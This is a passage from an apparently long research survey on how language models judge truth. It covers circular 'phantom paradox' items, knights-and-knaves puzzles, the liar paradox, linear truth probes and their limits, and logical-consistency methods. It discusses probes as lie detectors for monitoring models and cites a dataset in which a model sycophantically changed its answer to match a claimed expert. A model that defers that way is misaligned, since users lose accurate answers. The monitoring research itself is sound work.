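Difficulty alone does not explain the phantom paradoxes, because models rarely called the constraint twins inconsistent even though these were the hardest items. The most common wrong answer on the twins was UNDERDETERMINED.

For systems with no solution, models correctly answered INCONSISTENT 16% of the time in the constraint form and 64% in the circular form, so listing the rules as constraints didn't help them recognize contradictions. The form of the problem affected which wrong answer they tended to give. Someone with a set of rules that refer to one another would gain little by asking one of these models about a constraint version, and Bae suggests giving that version to a solver program instead.

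Unfamiliar wording is an unlikely cause, because all four models assigned a higher average probability per word-piece to the circular systems than to their grounded twins. Bae also renamed the claims in the twins to produce controls whose text was about as probable as that of the circular systems. The gap against these controls was 37.1 points. But this check adds less than it seems to, because the selected control was the original twin in 159 of 171 matches. Qwen had a match for only 12 of the 56 systems.

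The models seem to have trouble with circular dependence in general, not just with the word "true". Bae rewrote every circular system and its grounded twin with registers that are on or off instead of claims that are true or false. The gap between the circular and grounded versions was 32.1 points for registers and 29.9 for claims.

Models were only slightly less likely to call a circular system of claims inconsistent when guessing and revising would solve it. In 15 of the 56 systems, this method eventually reaches the solution from any initial guess. Llama-3.3-70B called these 15 systems inconsistent 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the rest, and the figures for Gemma were 57% and 63%. Bae made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is only suggestive.

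A smaller test used self-referential English sentences, such as "At least one is the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false." This sentence can only be true, while the version that begins with "Both are the case" can only be false. Kripke's construction leaves both versions unknown because it doesn't use the fact that the two halves must have opposite values. The models answered INCONSISTENT 23.4 points more often for such sentences than for grounded self-referential sentences with the same correct answers.

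That result is weaker evidence than the main test. The gap was 37.5 points for false sentences but 9.4 for true ones, and Llama-3.2-11B accounted for all of the gap on true sentences. The false sentences state a contradiction, so a person might well call them inconsistent even though they have a consistent truth value. Three of the models also called most of the grounded false sentences inconsistent. Qwen correctly labelled every liar, truth-teller and grounded sentence in this test, but called all eight ungrounded false sentences inconsistent.

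### Looking for the answer inside the models

Bae also looked for the correct answer in the models' internal activity at the end of the question, before they wrote anything. For each model, Bae derived a truth direction from 128 arithmetic statements such as "the sum of 35 and 34 equals 70", half of which were true. Bae then tested how well this direction separated items whose correct answer was TRUE from those whose answer was FALSE.

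| Items | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Grounded twins | 0.69–0.85 |
| Circular systems | 0.44–0.51 |
| Constraint twins | 0.52–0.60 |

The direction learned from arithmetic worked fairly well on grounded twins but no better than chance on circular systems. The models may not have worked out the circular systems yet. Solving a grounded twin takes a few short steps, which a model may be able to complete in a single pass, while solving a circular system requires supposing a value and tracing its consequences. The models could also have represented the correct value in a form that a direction learned from arithmetic could not detect.

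The lack of a readable answer doesn't alone explain the phantom paradoxes, because the answer was also nearly unreadable in constraint twins. Bae concludes that the error requires both circular dependence and an unsettled value. Within the circular systems, though, the internal signal didn't reliably predict which ones a model would call inconsistent. In Qwen and Llama-3.3-70B, the signal pointed less towards the correct answer on the systems the model called inconsistent than on the other circular systems, but in Gemma it pointed more towards the correct answer on the systems called inconsistent.

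Several of Bae's predictions about the models' internal states failed:

- The final layers did not revise their output more for circular systems than for grounded twins.
- Attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier words, did not spread out more for circular systems. By Bae's measure, it spread out very slightly less.
- Constraint twins did not resemble grounded twins internally. On the truth direction, they were closer to circular systems.

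Bae also trained a classifier on 15 internal measurements to tell which item in a pair was circular. It was almost perfect when trained and tested on the same model, but it did not work reliably on new models. When Bae trained it on three models and tested it on the fourth, its AUROC was 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.96 for Qwen, but 0.32 for Llama-3.2-11B and 0.05 for Gemma, where it got nearly every comparison backwards.

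### Knights and knaves

Researchers have more often tested circular claims with knights-and-knaves puzzles. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, so a person is a knight exactly when their statement is true. If A, B and C were people making the three claims above, A and B would be knights and C would be a knave. "I am a knave" is a form of the liar sentence, so neither a knight nor a knave can say it. "I am a knight" is a form of the truth-teller sentence, and either can say it.

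Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, give an example with three characters:

- Greeny: Pinky is a knave.
- Bluey: I am a knight.
- Pinky: Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave.

If Pinky were a knight, Greeny would be one too, but then Greeny's statement would make Pinky a knave. Pinky is therefore a knave, and Greeny is a knight. Pinky's statement must be false, but its part about Greeny is true, so its part about Bluey must be false and Bluey is a knight. Bluey's statement would settle nothing on its own, but because Pinky's statement is false, Bluey's must be true.

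A knights-and-knaves puzzle in which everyone comments on someone always contains a circle, because the number of people is finite and following the comments eventually leads back to someone already visited. As Bae points out, ordinary knights-and-knaves scores therefore cannot show whether a model's errors come from circularity or from general difficulty. Web of Lies avoids the circle by stating at the start that one person is honest.

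Mondorf and Plank tested six open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral families on 2,400 puzzles. A model had to identify every character correctly. The table shows the scores of Llama 3 70B, the best of the six, on puzzles built from self-descriptions, accusations and conjunctions.

| Characters | Guessing | Llama 3 70B, no examples | Llama 3 70B, eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
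| 3 | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| 4 | 6% | 22% | 26% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% | 21% |
| 6 | 2% | 10% | 20% |

As in the harder version of Web of Lies, part of the decline comes from the scoring. Without examples, the model scored 29% with three characters and 10% with six. If errors were independent, those scores would mean 66% and 68% accuracy per character, so the model may have been about equally good at judging each character in small and large puzzles. With worked examples, the accuracy per character falls from 84% to 76%. These estimates are rough because a mistake about one character often leads to a mistake about another.

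Llama 3 8B often made errors about what it means for someone to lie, while Llama 3 70B mostly went wrong when working out what follows if a statement is false. Replacing "knight" and "knave" with made-up words had little effect on accuracy.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, solved 86% of puzzles with eight people and 67% of those with 18. No other model they tested solved more than 70% of puzzles with two people or 11% of those with eight. A model could therefore already solve many large circles of claims in 2024, which is a reason to doubt that Bae's results apply to reasoning models.

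But a model can do well on these puzzles without being able to recognize a paradox. Test designers normally remove every puzzle that doesn't have exactly one solution, so a model loses no points by always assuming there is one. Only about 30% of the eight-person puzzles that Xie and colleagues' program generated at random had exactly one solution. Mondorf and Plank left puzzles with no solution or several to future work. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), which still calls the task challenging, also uses only puzzles with a single solution.

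Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on knights-and-knaves puzzles, then tested them with the roles swapped, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. Accuracy fell to nearly zero, which suggests that the models had learned to associate "knight" with honesty and did not apply the new definition. However, training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes, so the models had not merely memorized the answers.

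Knights-and-knaves puzzles are now common training material because a program can generate any number of them and check the answers. *Logic-RL* (2025) uses them for reinforcement learning, and *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) translates them into constraints for a solver to check. In *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025), a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved from 19.4% to 81% on puzzles with three to seven characters after learning from a larger model's written reasoning. A newer model's high score may therefore partly reflect practice on this kind of puzzle.

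### Sentences about their own words

A sentence can refer to itself without mentioning truth. "This sentence has five words" is true, as anyone can check by counting. Its truth doesn't depend on its own truth, so it isn't circular in the way the liar sentence is.

In *I am a Strange Dataset*, Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024) tested models on 200 pairs of self-referential sentences. The sentences in each pair begin the same way but end differently. For example, "The penultimate word in this sentence is" can end with "is" or "sentence". The correct ending is "is", because adding a word makes the existing "is" second to last. "Sentence" would be correct only for the unfinished text.

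In January 2024, GPT-4 scored between 59% and 66% across the measures, where guessing gives 50%. Other models, including Llama 2 70B and Claude 2, generally scored close to 50%. People without special training scored between 89% and 93%.

To test whether self-reference caused the errors, Thrush and colleagues replaced "this sentence" with "the following sentence" in 95 of the pairs and placed the original sentence after it. Each claim was then about another sentence instead of itself. GPT-4's scores rose by 1 to 12 points, but only the largest increase was clearly more than chance. Most of its errors must have had other causes, such as poor counting or weak knowledge of grammar.

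These results are too old to show what current models can do. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) still describes the dataset using its 2024 result, in which models performed at or near chance.

### What would be a good answer to a liar sentence?

When the instructions allow only true and false and define "inconsistent" as having no solution, the correct label for the liar sentence is INCONSISTENT. Without such instructions, every verdict is controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tarski seems to have taken the paradox to show that the ordinary notion of truth is incoherent. More commonly, philosophers conclude that truth obeys subtler rules than the T-schema. Others have argued that truth is vague, or that the paradox shows something about how definitions work.

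A popular answer is that the liar sentence, "This claim is false", is neither true nor false. This avoids the contradiction there, but not in "This claim is not true". If that second claim is neither true nor false, then it is not true, so it is true after all. Kripke's construction leaves both sentences undefined, but he acknowledged that the statement "the liar sentence is not true" then has to belong to a higher-level language. A model that answers "neither" to the first sentence should be able to explain this problem when asked about the second, so asking a follow-up question is a better test than asking for a single verdict.

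A model should also avoid using the paradox to prove unrelated claims. Consider the sentence "Either this sentence is not true or 1 = 0." If it is not true, its first half holds, which makes the whole sentence true. So it must be true. But then its first half is false, so 1 = 0. The same argument would work with any other claim in place of "1 = 0". A good answer would trace the problem to the assumptions about truth or logic, even without identifying which one to give up.

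Answering with a probability of 50% doesn't solve the problem, even though it is the only answer that satisfies the T-schema, which requires the liar's probability p to equal 1 − p. A 50% answer suggests that the liar is either true or false and that we don't know which, but under ordinary logic it can be neither. A bet on it could therefore never be settled consistently, so researchers should leave liar sentences out of consistency tests based on bets or score them separately.

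## Is there a single internal signal of truth that holds at every level?

A model's answers can be inconsistent even when its internal activity separates true claims from false ones. Researchers have therefore looked for a truth direction, a line in the model's activation space with true claims towards one end and false claims towards the other. If the same direction separated true from false among atomic claims, negations, conjunctions and claims about other claims, it could show what the model represents as true even where its answers conflict.

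The evidence comes from open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. In several of them, one direction separates simple facts and their negations very well, but the separation weakens when a claim takes several steps to check.

### Finding a truth direction

While a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers for every word-piece. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually take the list for the last word-piece, because only that list can include information from the whole sentence. They then treat it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

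The simplest method is to run many true and false claims through the model, average the points in each group, and subtract the false average from the true one. Suppose each point had only two numbers, and the true claims averaged (3, 1) and the false claims (1, 2). The direction is (2, −1). To score a new claim at (2.5, 1.2), we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the results, which gives 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1.2 = 3.8. This is higher than 2.5, the score of the point halfway between the two averages, so the probe classifies the new claim as true.

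A logistic probe learns the weights that best predict the labels and turns each score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the score minus the cut-off. The weights in the example give a score of 3.8, and the cut-off is 2.5, so z is 1.3 and the probability is 0.79.

A probe has thousands of numbers to choose from, so it might find a pattern unrelated to what the model learned. To rule this out, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained probes on statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the model with its trained weights. The pattern therefore comes from the model's training, though it could still reflect something that is only correlated with truth.

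### Consistency in place of labels

Both methods need claims that people already know to be true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues replaced these labels with a consistency requirement. They paired opposite statements, such as a question answered "Yes" and the same question answered "No", and looked for a direction in the model's activations that gave the two statements opposite values. They first subtracted the average activation from the "Yes" and "No" groups separately, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "No".

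Let p be the probe's probability for a claim and q its probability for the negation. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs:

[p − (1 − q)]² + [min(p, q)]².

The first term is zero when p and q sum to 1. The second penalizes probabilities near 0.5, because without it a probe that gave 0.5 to every statement would have zero loss. The table applies the loss to "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

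| p | q | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.1225 | 0.1450 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.6400 | 0.8100 | 1.4500 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although one probe labels "Paris is in France" as true and the other labels it as false. The method can find a line that separates the two groups of statements, but outside information is needed to determine which group is true.

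The method also cannot distinguish truth from other properties that reverse under negation. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is whether most Westerners believe a claim. If they do, they disbelieve its negation, so a probe that tracked their opinions would also have a low loss. In practice, the method is less accurate than training with labels. In *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), it averaged 84.8% accuracy on topics outside the training data, compared with 92.2% for the difference of averages and 94.6% for a logistic probe. Its results also varied much more between training runs.

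### Why probes fail on "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that judged whether simple statements were true with high accuracy, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to 40–60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences. They concluded that the probes had learned a property that coincided with truth only in the original data.

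In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that a probe trained on both plain and negated statements about one topic also worked on other topics and new types of statement, but a probe trained only on plain statements failed on negated ones. These results left open whether the models had one truth direction or several.

Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with two directions. They approximated the activation for a statement as

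μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the average activation for statements on the same topic and of the same form. The number τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, while p (no longer a probability) is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The other direction, t_P, reverses when the statement contains "not".

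| Statement | τ | p | τ × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain. | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain. | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The last column is the truth value the statement would have without its "not". A statement's position along t_P therefore depends on whether the atomic claim inside it is true, while its position along t_G depends on whether the whole statement is true.

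In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across plain and negated statements combined. Along t_P, the AUROC was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models.

The equation also predicts when a probe trained only on plain statements will fail. For these statements, the true average minus the false average is 2(t_G + t_P), so that is the direction the difference of averages finds. For negated statements, the same subtraction gives 2(t_G − t_P). The probe's average score for true negated statements therefore exceeds its average for false ones by

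4(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding them, and |t| is the length of t. If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it cannot separate them. If t_P is longer, it ranks them backwards.

### From layer to layer

All three cases occur in the same model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate logistic probe at every layer of the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, they also measured how much of the truth-related variation each of Bürger's two directions explained. The table uses these shares as a rough guide to the squared lengths in the formula.

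| Layer | Share for t_P | Share for t_G | Predicted result on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.09 | reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | no separation |
| 16 | smaller than t_G | larger than t_P | correct |

The results fit the predictions. By layer 8, probes trained on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so they rated nearly every false negation as truer than nearly every true one. In the middle layers, the same method produced probes that worked on both plain and negated statements. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a closely related model, where a probe trained on plain statements did not separate true negated statements from false ones.

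Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes may read surface features instead of truth. The table of signs suggests more specifically that early layers may register whether "Paris" goes with "France", and later layers may process the "not". That would match the order in which a reader applies the rule for negation. But the early signal could also be an association between two names rather than a judgement about a claim.

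The dependence on layers also affects an earlier argument about model size. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. It counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5, which is a low standard.

| Model (base and chat versions unless stated) | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 on negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
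| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

They argued that weaker models have no consistent truth direction for the probes to find. More capable models clearly did better. A *Geometry of Truth* author reported the same trend among Llama 2 models in a comment on the post *How well do truth probes generalise*. However, the six-topic study used only one layer per model, chosen by how far apart true and false statements were. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong, so some of that model's failures might disappear a few layers later.

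### "And", "or" and counting

Probes trained on atomic claims and simple negations also separate true conjunctions and disjunctions from false ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, they did so on all six topics, though notably less well for disjunctions on three of them.

But AUROC is a weak test of whether a signal follows the rules for "and" and "or", because it measures only whether true items score higher than false ones, whatever the cut-off. A signal that only counts how many of the two parts are true would get a perfect AUROC on "and" claims and on "or" claims when each is tested separately, even though the two need different cut-offs.

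| Facts | Count | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both parts true | 2 | true | true |
| one part true | 1 | false | true |
| neither part true | 0 | false | false |

A signal that only counts how many parts of a two-part claim are true would score every true conjunction above every false one, and every true disjunction above every false one. It would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on each type, even though it ignores the connective. It would give "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" the same score as "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain", although only the second is true.

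A better test applies one cut-off to both types together. Bürger and colleagues came closer to this by training classifiers only on plain and negated statements, then measuring their accuracy on statements with "and" and "or". Their classifier, which uses t_G and a direction that detects negation, was more accurate than a logistic probe or the method of Burns and colleagues. They found that adding conjunctions and disjunctions to the training data barely improved the separation. With or without these statements, two directions captured most of the truth-related variation that a linear method could find.

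Poulis and colleagues extended the range of difficulty with six factual tasks and three arithmetic ones. Half the statements in each task were true.

| Task | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | Oslo is in Norway. |
| F1 | one fact and "not" | Oslo is not in Chile. |
| F2 | two facts and "and" | Oslo is in Norway and Lima is in Peru. |
| F3 | counting over two cities | Exactly two of these cities are in Italy: Rome, Milan. |
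| F4 | counting over five cities | Exactly two of these cities are in Italy: Rome, Oslo, Lima, Milan, Cairo. |
| F5 | two counts over six cities | Exactly two of these cities are in Italy and one is in Peru: Rome, Oslo, Lima, Milan, Cairo, Quito. |
| A1 | one operation | 12 + 9 = 21 |
| A2 | two operations | (12 + 9) − 5 = 16 |
| A3 | three operations | (8 + 4) / (5 − 2) = 4 |

When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same task, the results were almost perfect for F0 to F3 by the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. For F4, the AUROC was only about 0.75. They then varied the length of the list and found that the drop appeared once the list had three cities, and that increasing it to five made little further difference.

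Training probes on harder data did not solve the problem. A probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of about 0.6 on F4. In arithmetic, probes could detect truth only in later layers, and probes trained on one operation did much worse on two operations and worse still on three. Probes trained on two operations had an AUROC of about 0.65 on three. Performance declined on harder tasks in all four models.

The sudden drop at three cities makes sense if the signal depends on simple combinations of facts. With two cities, "exactly two" is a conjunction, so a model can check it by checking that both are in the country. With longer lists, the number of matching cities must equal the number stated, so more matches do not make the statement more likely to be true. A signal that only added up the true parts would therefore be nearly useless.

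Alternatively, the models may not have worked out the answers in a single pass, as may also have happened with Bae's circular claims. To settle this, researchers would have to compare the probes' outputs with the models' own answers to the same items, which Poulis and colleagues leave to future work.

Asking a model to judge a statement also changes the signal. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements placed after the question "Is the following correct?". At many layers, probes trained on bare statements worked much less well on statements that followed the question. In the Llama models, however, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to F0, F1 and F2 with the question and poorly without it. In the Gemma models, the question mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks to the simple ones. A prefix of random words had little effect on the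 layers where truth became readable, so the longer prompt was not the only cause.

None of these tasks applies the words "is true" or "is false" to a claim. The closest evidence on truth predicates is from Bae's grounded twins, where some signal carried over from arithmetic to claims about other claims, but it was much weaker than for simple facts.

### Different kinds of truth

A single truth signal should also work across subjects. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A probe trained on any one of these subjects worked well on the others. This is evidence for a fairly general signal, because claims like "Frodo carried the One Ring" and "a triangle has three sides" are true for very different reasons.

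The probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on two further datasets about lying. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to match a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt called for dishonest statements, and true statements were labeled as lies because they went against the request. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

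Ying and colleagues take this combined probe's success as evidence for a general truth direction. But a probe of literal truth should classify the second lying dataset in reverse, because true statements are labeled dishonest there and correct in the other datasets. The combined probe must therefore also respond to something else, such as whether a statement is appropriate to the situation. Similarly, a model that defers to an apparent expert may have changed its view rather than lied.

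Researchers often compare two probes by the angle between them, but activations hardly vary along most of their thousands of dimensions, so probes can differ greatly along those dimensions and still classify inputs almost identically. Ying and colleagues therefore used a measure that gives more weight to dimensions in which the activations vary. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. This makes the large angles that Poulis and colleagues found between probes trained with and without a question weak evidence of separate truth signals, and the poor transfer between those probes is better evidence.

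General and specialized directions can coexist. After Ying and colleagues removed the general directions from the activations, they could still find others that worked well for one subject but were near chance for the rest. A probe trained on one subject may mix the two kinds, so a general direction may exist even if the probe fails on other subjects.

A model may have no basis for judging some claims true or false. If it has never seen the name in "Zorvath is in France", it may have no more reason to accept the negation than the claim. The training loss used by Burns and colleagues still pushes the probe's score for one of the two towards 1. Poulis and colleagues cite work that trained probes to sort claims into true, false and neither, and found a signal for "neither" in 16 open models that was distinct from the signals for truth and falsehood. A low score from an ordinary probe can therefore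 mean "not recognized as true" rather than "false".

### When would such a signal be a belief?

A model might need to track truth to predict text well, even though nobody trained it specifically to do so. For this reason, the post *Still no lie detector for LLMs* treats whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions offer a way to answer it.

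The signal should be accurate on claims about which we would expect the model to have true beliefs. Truth directions often reach an AUROC above 0.95 on simple facts. But researchers need settled, unambiguous facts to train and test a probe, and such facts are usually also widely believed and easy to look up. High accuracy on them therefore can't show whether the probe detects truth, popularity, or ease of lookup. Testing it on true claims that most people reject would separate truth from popularity, provided the model had learned those claims.

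**Coherence** requires that the values obey the rules of logic, extend to compound claims, and stay the same when only the wording changes. The values meet this standard for negation in the middle layers but not in the early ones. The evidence for "and" and "or" is promising but incomplete, because most of it uses AUROC. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested probes on statements that followed supporting or contradicting sentences, and found that context that should not affect a statement's truth often changed the probes' output.

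Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the signal work in every domain. A direction that reverses between plain and negated claims fails this condition, even if it is accurate on each kind separately. Herrmann and Levinstein allow the location of the signal to vary predictably. Marks and Tegmark found that probes worked better at later layers as claims gained connectives, and a method that selected the right layer for each claim could still count as uniform. Selecting the layer would not help with the counting tasks, since Poulis and colleagues found no layer where the signal was strong.

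An internal signal of truth should influence what the model writes. Researchers test this by changing the activations along the signal's direction and observing the output. Marks and Tegmark found that such changes strongly affected how models labelled statements as true or false. Ying and colleagues used 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer to the probability it gave a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average (about a 5% increase in the ratio), while the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about a 7% decrease).

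These effects are small, and the general direction came partly from data about deferring to users, which may explain why it did harm. Still, the direction that best met the uniformity condition was not the one the model used to answer factual questions. It may be a summary that researchers can compute from several specialized signals but that the model doesn't rely on. Such a summary would help people monitor a model, but it would be a poor candidate for the model's beliefs under Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions.

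### A sentence that every probe gets wrong

Even a much better probe would make some mistakes. In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma applies Tarski's reasoning about the liar paradox to the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is true if the probe outputs FALSE and false if it outputs TRUE, so the probe is wrong either way.

The phrase "this sentence" is convenient but not essential. Logicians have proved that for any property S that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence D such that

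D is true if and only if D does not have S.

Arithmetic can express what any computer program outputs, so S can be "the probe outputs TRUE for this input". The corresponding D is true exactly when the probe does not output TRUE for D. The argument does not require the probe to be linear, so it also applies to nonlinear classifiers and to any other program that must label every sentence true or false.

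The sentence has an ordinary truth value, although Jansma calls the result a paradox. Unlike the liar sentence, it refers to the output of a particular program rather than to truth, so anyone can find its truth value by running the probe. A second probe could classify it correctly, much as a higher-level language in Tarski's hierarchy can define truth for the language below it. But the second probe would misclassify another sentence about itself.

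Allowing the probe to abstain helps only in part. If it abstains on the sentence "The probe does not output TRUE for this sentence," it makes no mistake, but the sentence is true. A probe can therefore avoid errors of this kind only by leaving some true sentences without a verdict.

Jansma also tried the attack on a probe for Qwen3.5-4B. After training on 120 labelled sentences, the probe classified 94% of 36 held-out sentences correctly, with an AUROC of 0.98. Both errors were about arithmetic, including "five times seven is thirty-five". The probe also accurately scored self-referential sentences with a clear truth value, such as "This sentence is written in English", but its scores for the attack sentences varied widely and followed no sensible pattern.

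The experiment illustrates the argument but could not have refuted it, because either verdict would have been wrong. It does suggest that self-reference alone was not the problem. The two arithmetic mistakes matter more in practice, because no theorem made them unavoidable.

The argument rules out a probe that is right about every sentence, but it doesn't limit a probe's accuracy on ordinary claims about cities, medicines or a model's plans. Similarly, the existence of undecidable statements rules out a method for settling every question in mathematics. Jansma draws the same comparison and still expects truth probes to be useful for understanding models and noticing misaligned behaviour. The trouble with counting over three cities is a far more serious limitation than the sentence about the probe.

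### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to allow truth scores between 0 and 1. Jansma points out that "This sentence is not true" can then consistently have the value ½, but that "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" leads to a new contradiction. If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1. If its score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should score 0.

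Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a system can handle such sentences if it is slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. Let P be the probabilities that the system assigns. They required that for any sentence φ and any fractions a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If the probability of φ lies strictly between two fractions, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it lies between them. The fractions can be as close together as we like, so the system's information about its own probabilities is accurate to any desired precision, but not necessarily exact.

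Now let G be the sentence "My probability for G is less than 0.5", and consider the three possible cases.

- If P(G) were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that. This is what G claims, so P(G) would have to be 1, which is a contradiction.
- If P(G) were above 0.5, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would have to be 0, which is also a contradiction.
- If P(G) is exactly 0.5, the requirement tells the system only that its probability is very close to 0.5. It can remain uncertain whether the value lies just below, so there is no contradiction.

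Christiano and colleagues proved that some assignment of probabilities meets this requirement for every sentence at once and obeys the ordinary laws of probability. A single language can therefore include statements about the probabilities of its own sentences, without Tarski's separate levels.

The system is still not a perfect judge of truth, because it gives G an even chance even though someone outside it can see that P(G) is exactly 0.5 and G is therefore false. The proof also shows only that suitable probabilities exist, and gives no practical way to compute them. As Jansma notes, an ordinary logistic probe does not gain this property just because its output lies between 0 and 1. Nothing in its training would push the score for a sentence like G towards 0.5.

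## Can training make a model's judgements logically consistent?

Training can make a model's answers much more consistent, at least for the kinds of logical rule it was trained on. The improvement may not carry over to other rules. One model that learned to follow "if" almost perfectly still contradicted itself on "not" almost every time. Consistent answers can also be wrong, so every method needs a way to tie answers to the facts.

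Most of the evidence comes from open models released between 2021 and 2024, with at most 70 billion parameters.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Early methods left the model unchanged and corrected its answers with a separate program. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) stored the yes-or-no answers of Macaw, a question-answering model, and its confidence in each. They also collected 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", and set a penalty for breaking each one. A solver then searched for the truth values with the lowest total penalty for broken rules and changed answers.

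Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the claim that a swallow is a bird and 0.6 to the claim that a swallow is a fish. The penalty for classifying something as both is 1.

| Final answers | Penalty for changed answers | Penalty for the broken rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird and fish | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| bird, not fish | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| fish, not bird | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| neither | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

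The solver chooses the second row. If the two confidences were swapped, it would output that a swallow is a fish. The method therefore improves accuracy only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

Kassner and colleagues also added stored answers to later prompts as reminders. In their example, the model's output is wrong when it is asked whether swallows have gills, but correct when the prompt includes the fact that swallows are not fish. They report that the solver and the reminders improved both accuracy and consistency.

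People had to supply the rules for this system. ConCoRD, the method in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (2022), instead uses a second model to estimate how the answers are related, and it doesn't require fine-tuning either. But a solver can only reconcile answers it is given together, so answers from different sessions can still contradict each other.

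### Reasoning with contradictory answers

In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every claim, so one conflict among a model's answers would make everything provable. Paraconsistent logics are designed to prevent this. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues use one in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) to reason over a model's answers without first removing the contradictions. For each atomic claim, they ask the model separately whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it.

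| Can verify | Can refute | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the claim is true |
| no | yes | the claim is false |
| no | no | the model lacks the knowledge to decide |
| yes | yes | the model's information conflicts |

Another value covers replies that give no verdict. In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it.

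The model judges only atomic claims, and logical rules determine the verdicts on compound claims. "Not" swaps the answers on verification and refutation. If every reply contains a verdict, "A and B" counts as verified when the model can verify both parts, and as refuted when it can refute either part. Compound judgements therefore follow the logical rules by design, as in Asher and Bhar's treatment of "not". The system also stores the first verdict on each atomic claim, so the verdict cannot change during a proof.

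Allen and colleagues proved that the logic stays sound and complete when a model supplies the verdicts. Its proof rules derive exactly the conclusions that follow from the premises, whatever verdicts the model gives on the atomic claims. The proof doesn't guarantee that those verdicts are correct. If the model wrongly verifies "Rome is in Spain", the rules will derive valid conclusions from a false premise.

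### Penalizing broken rules during training

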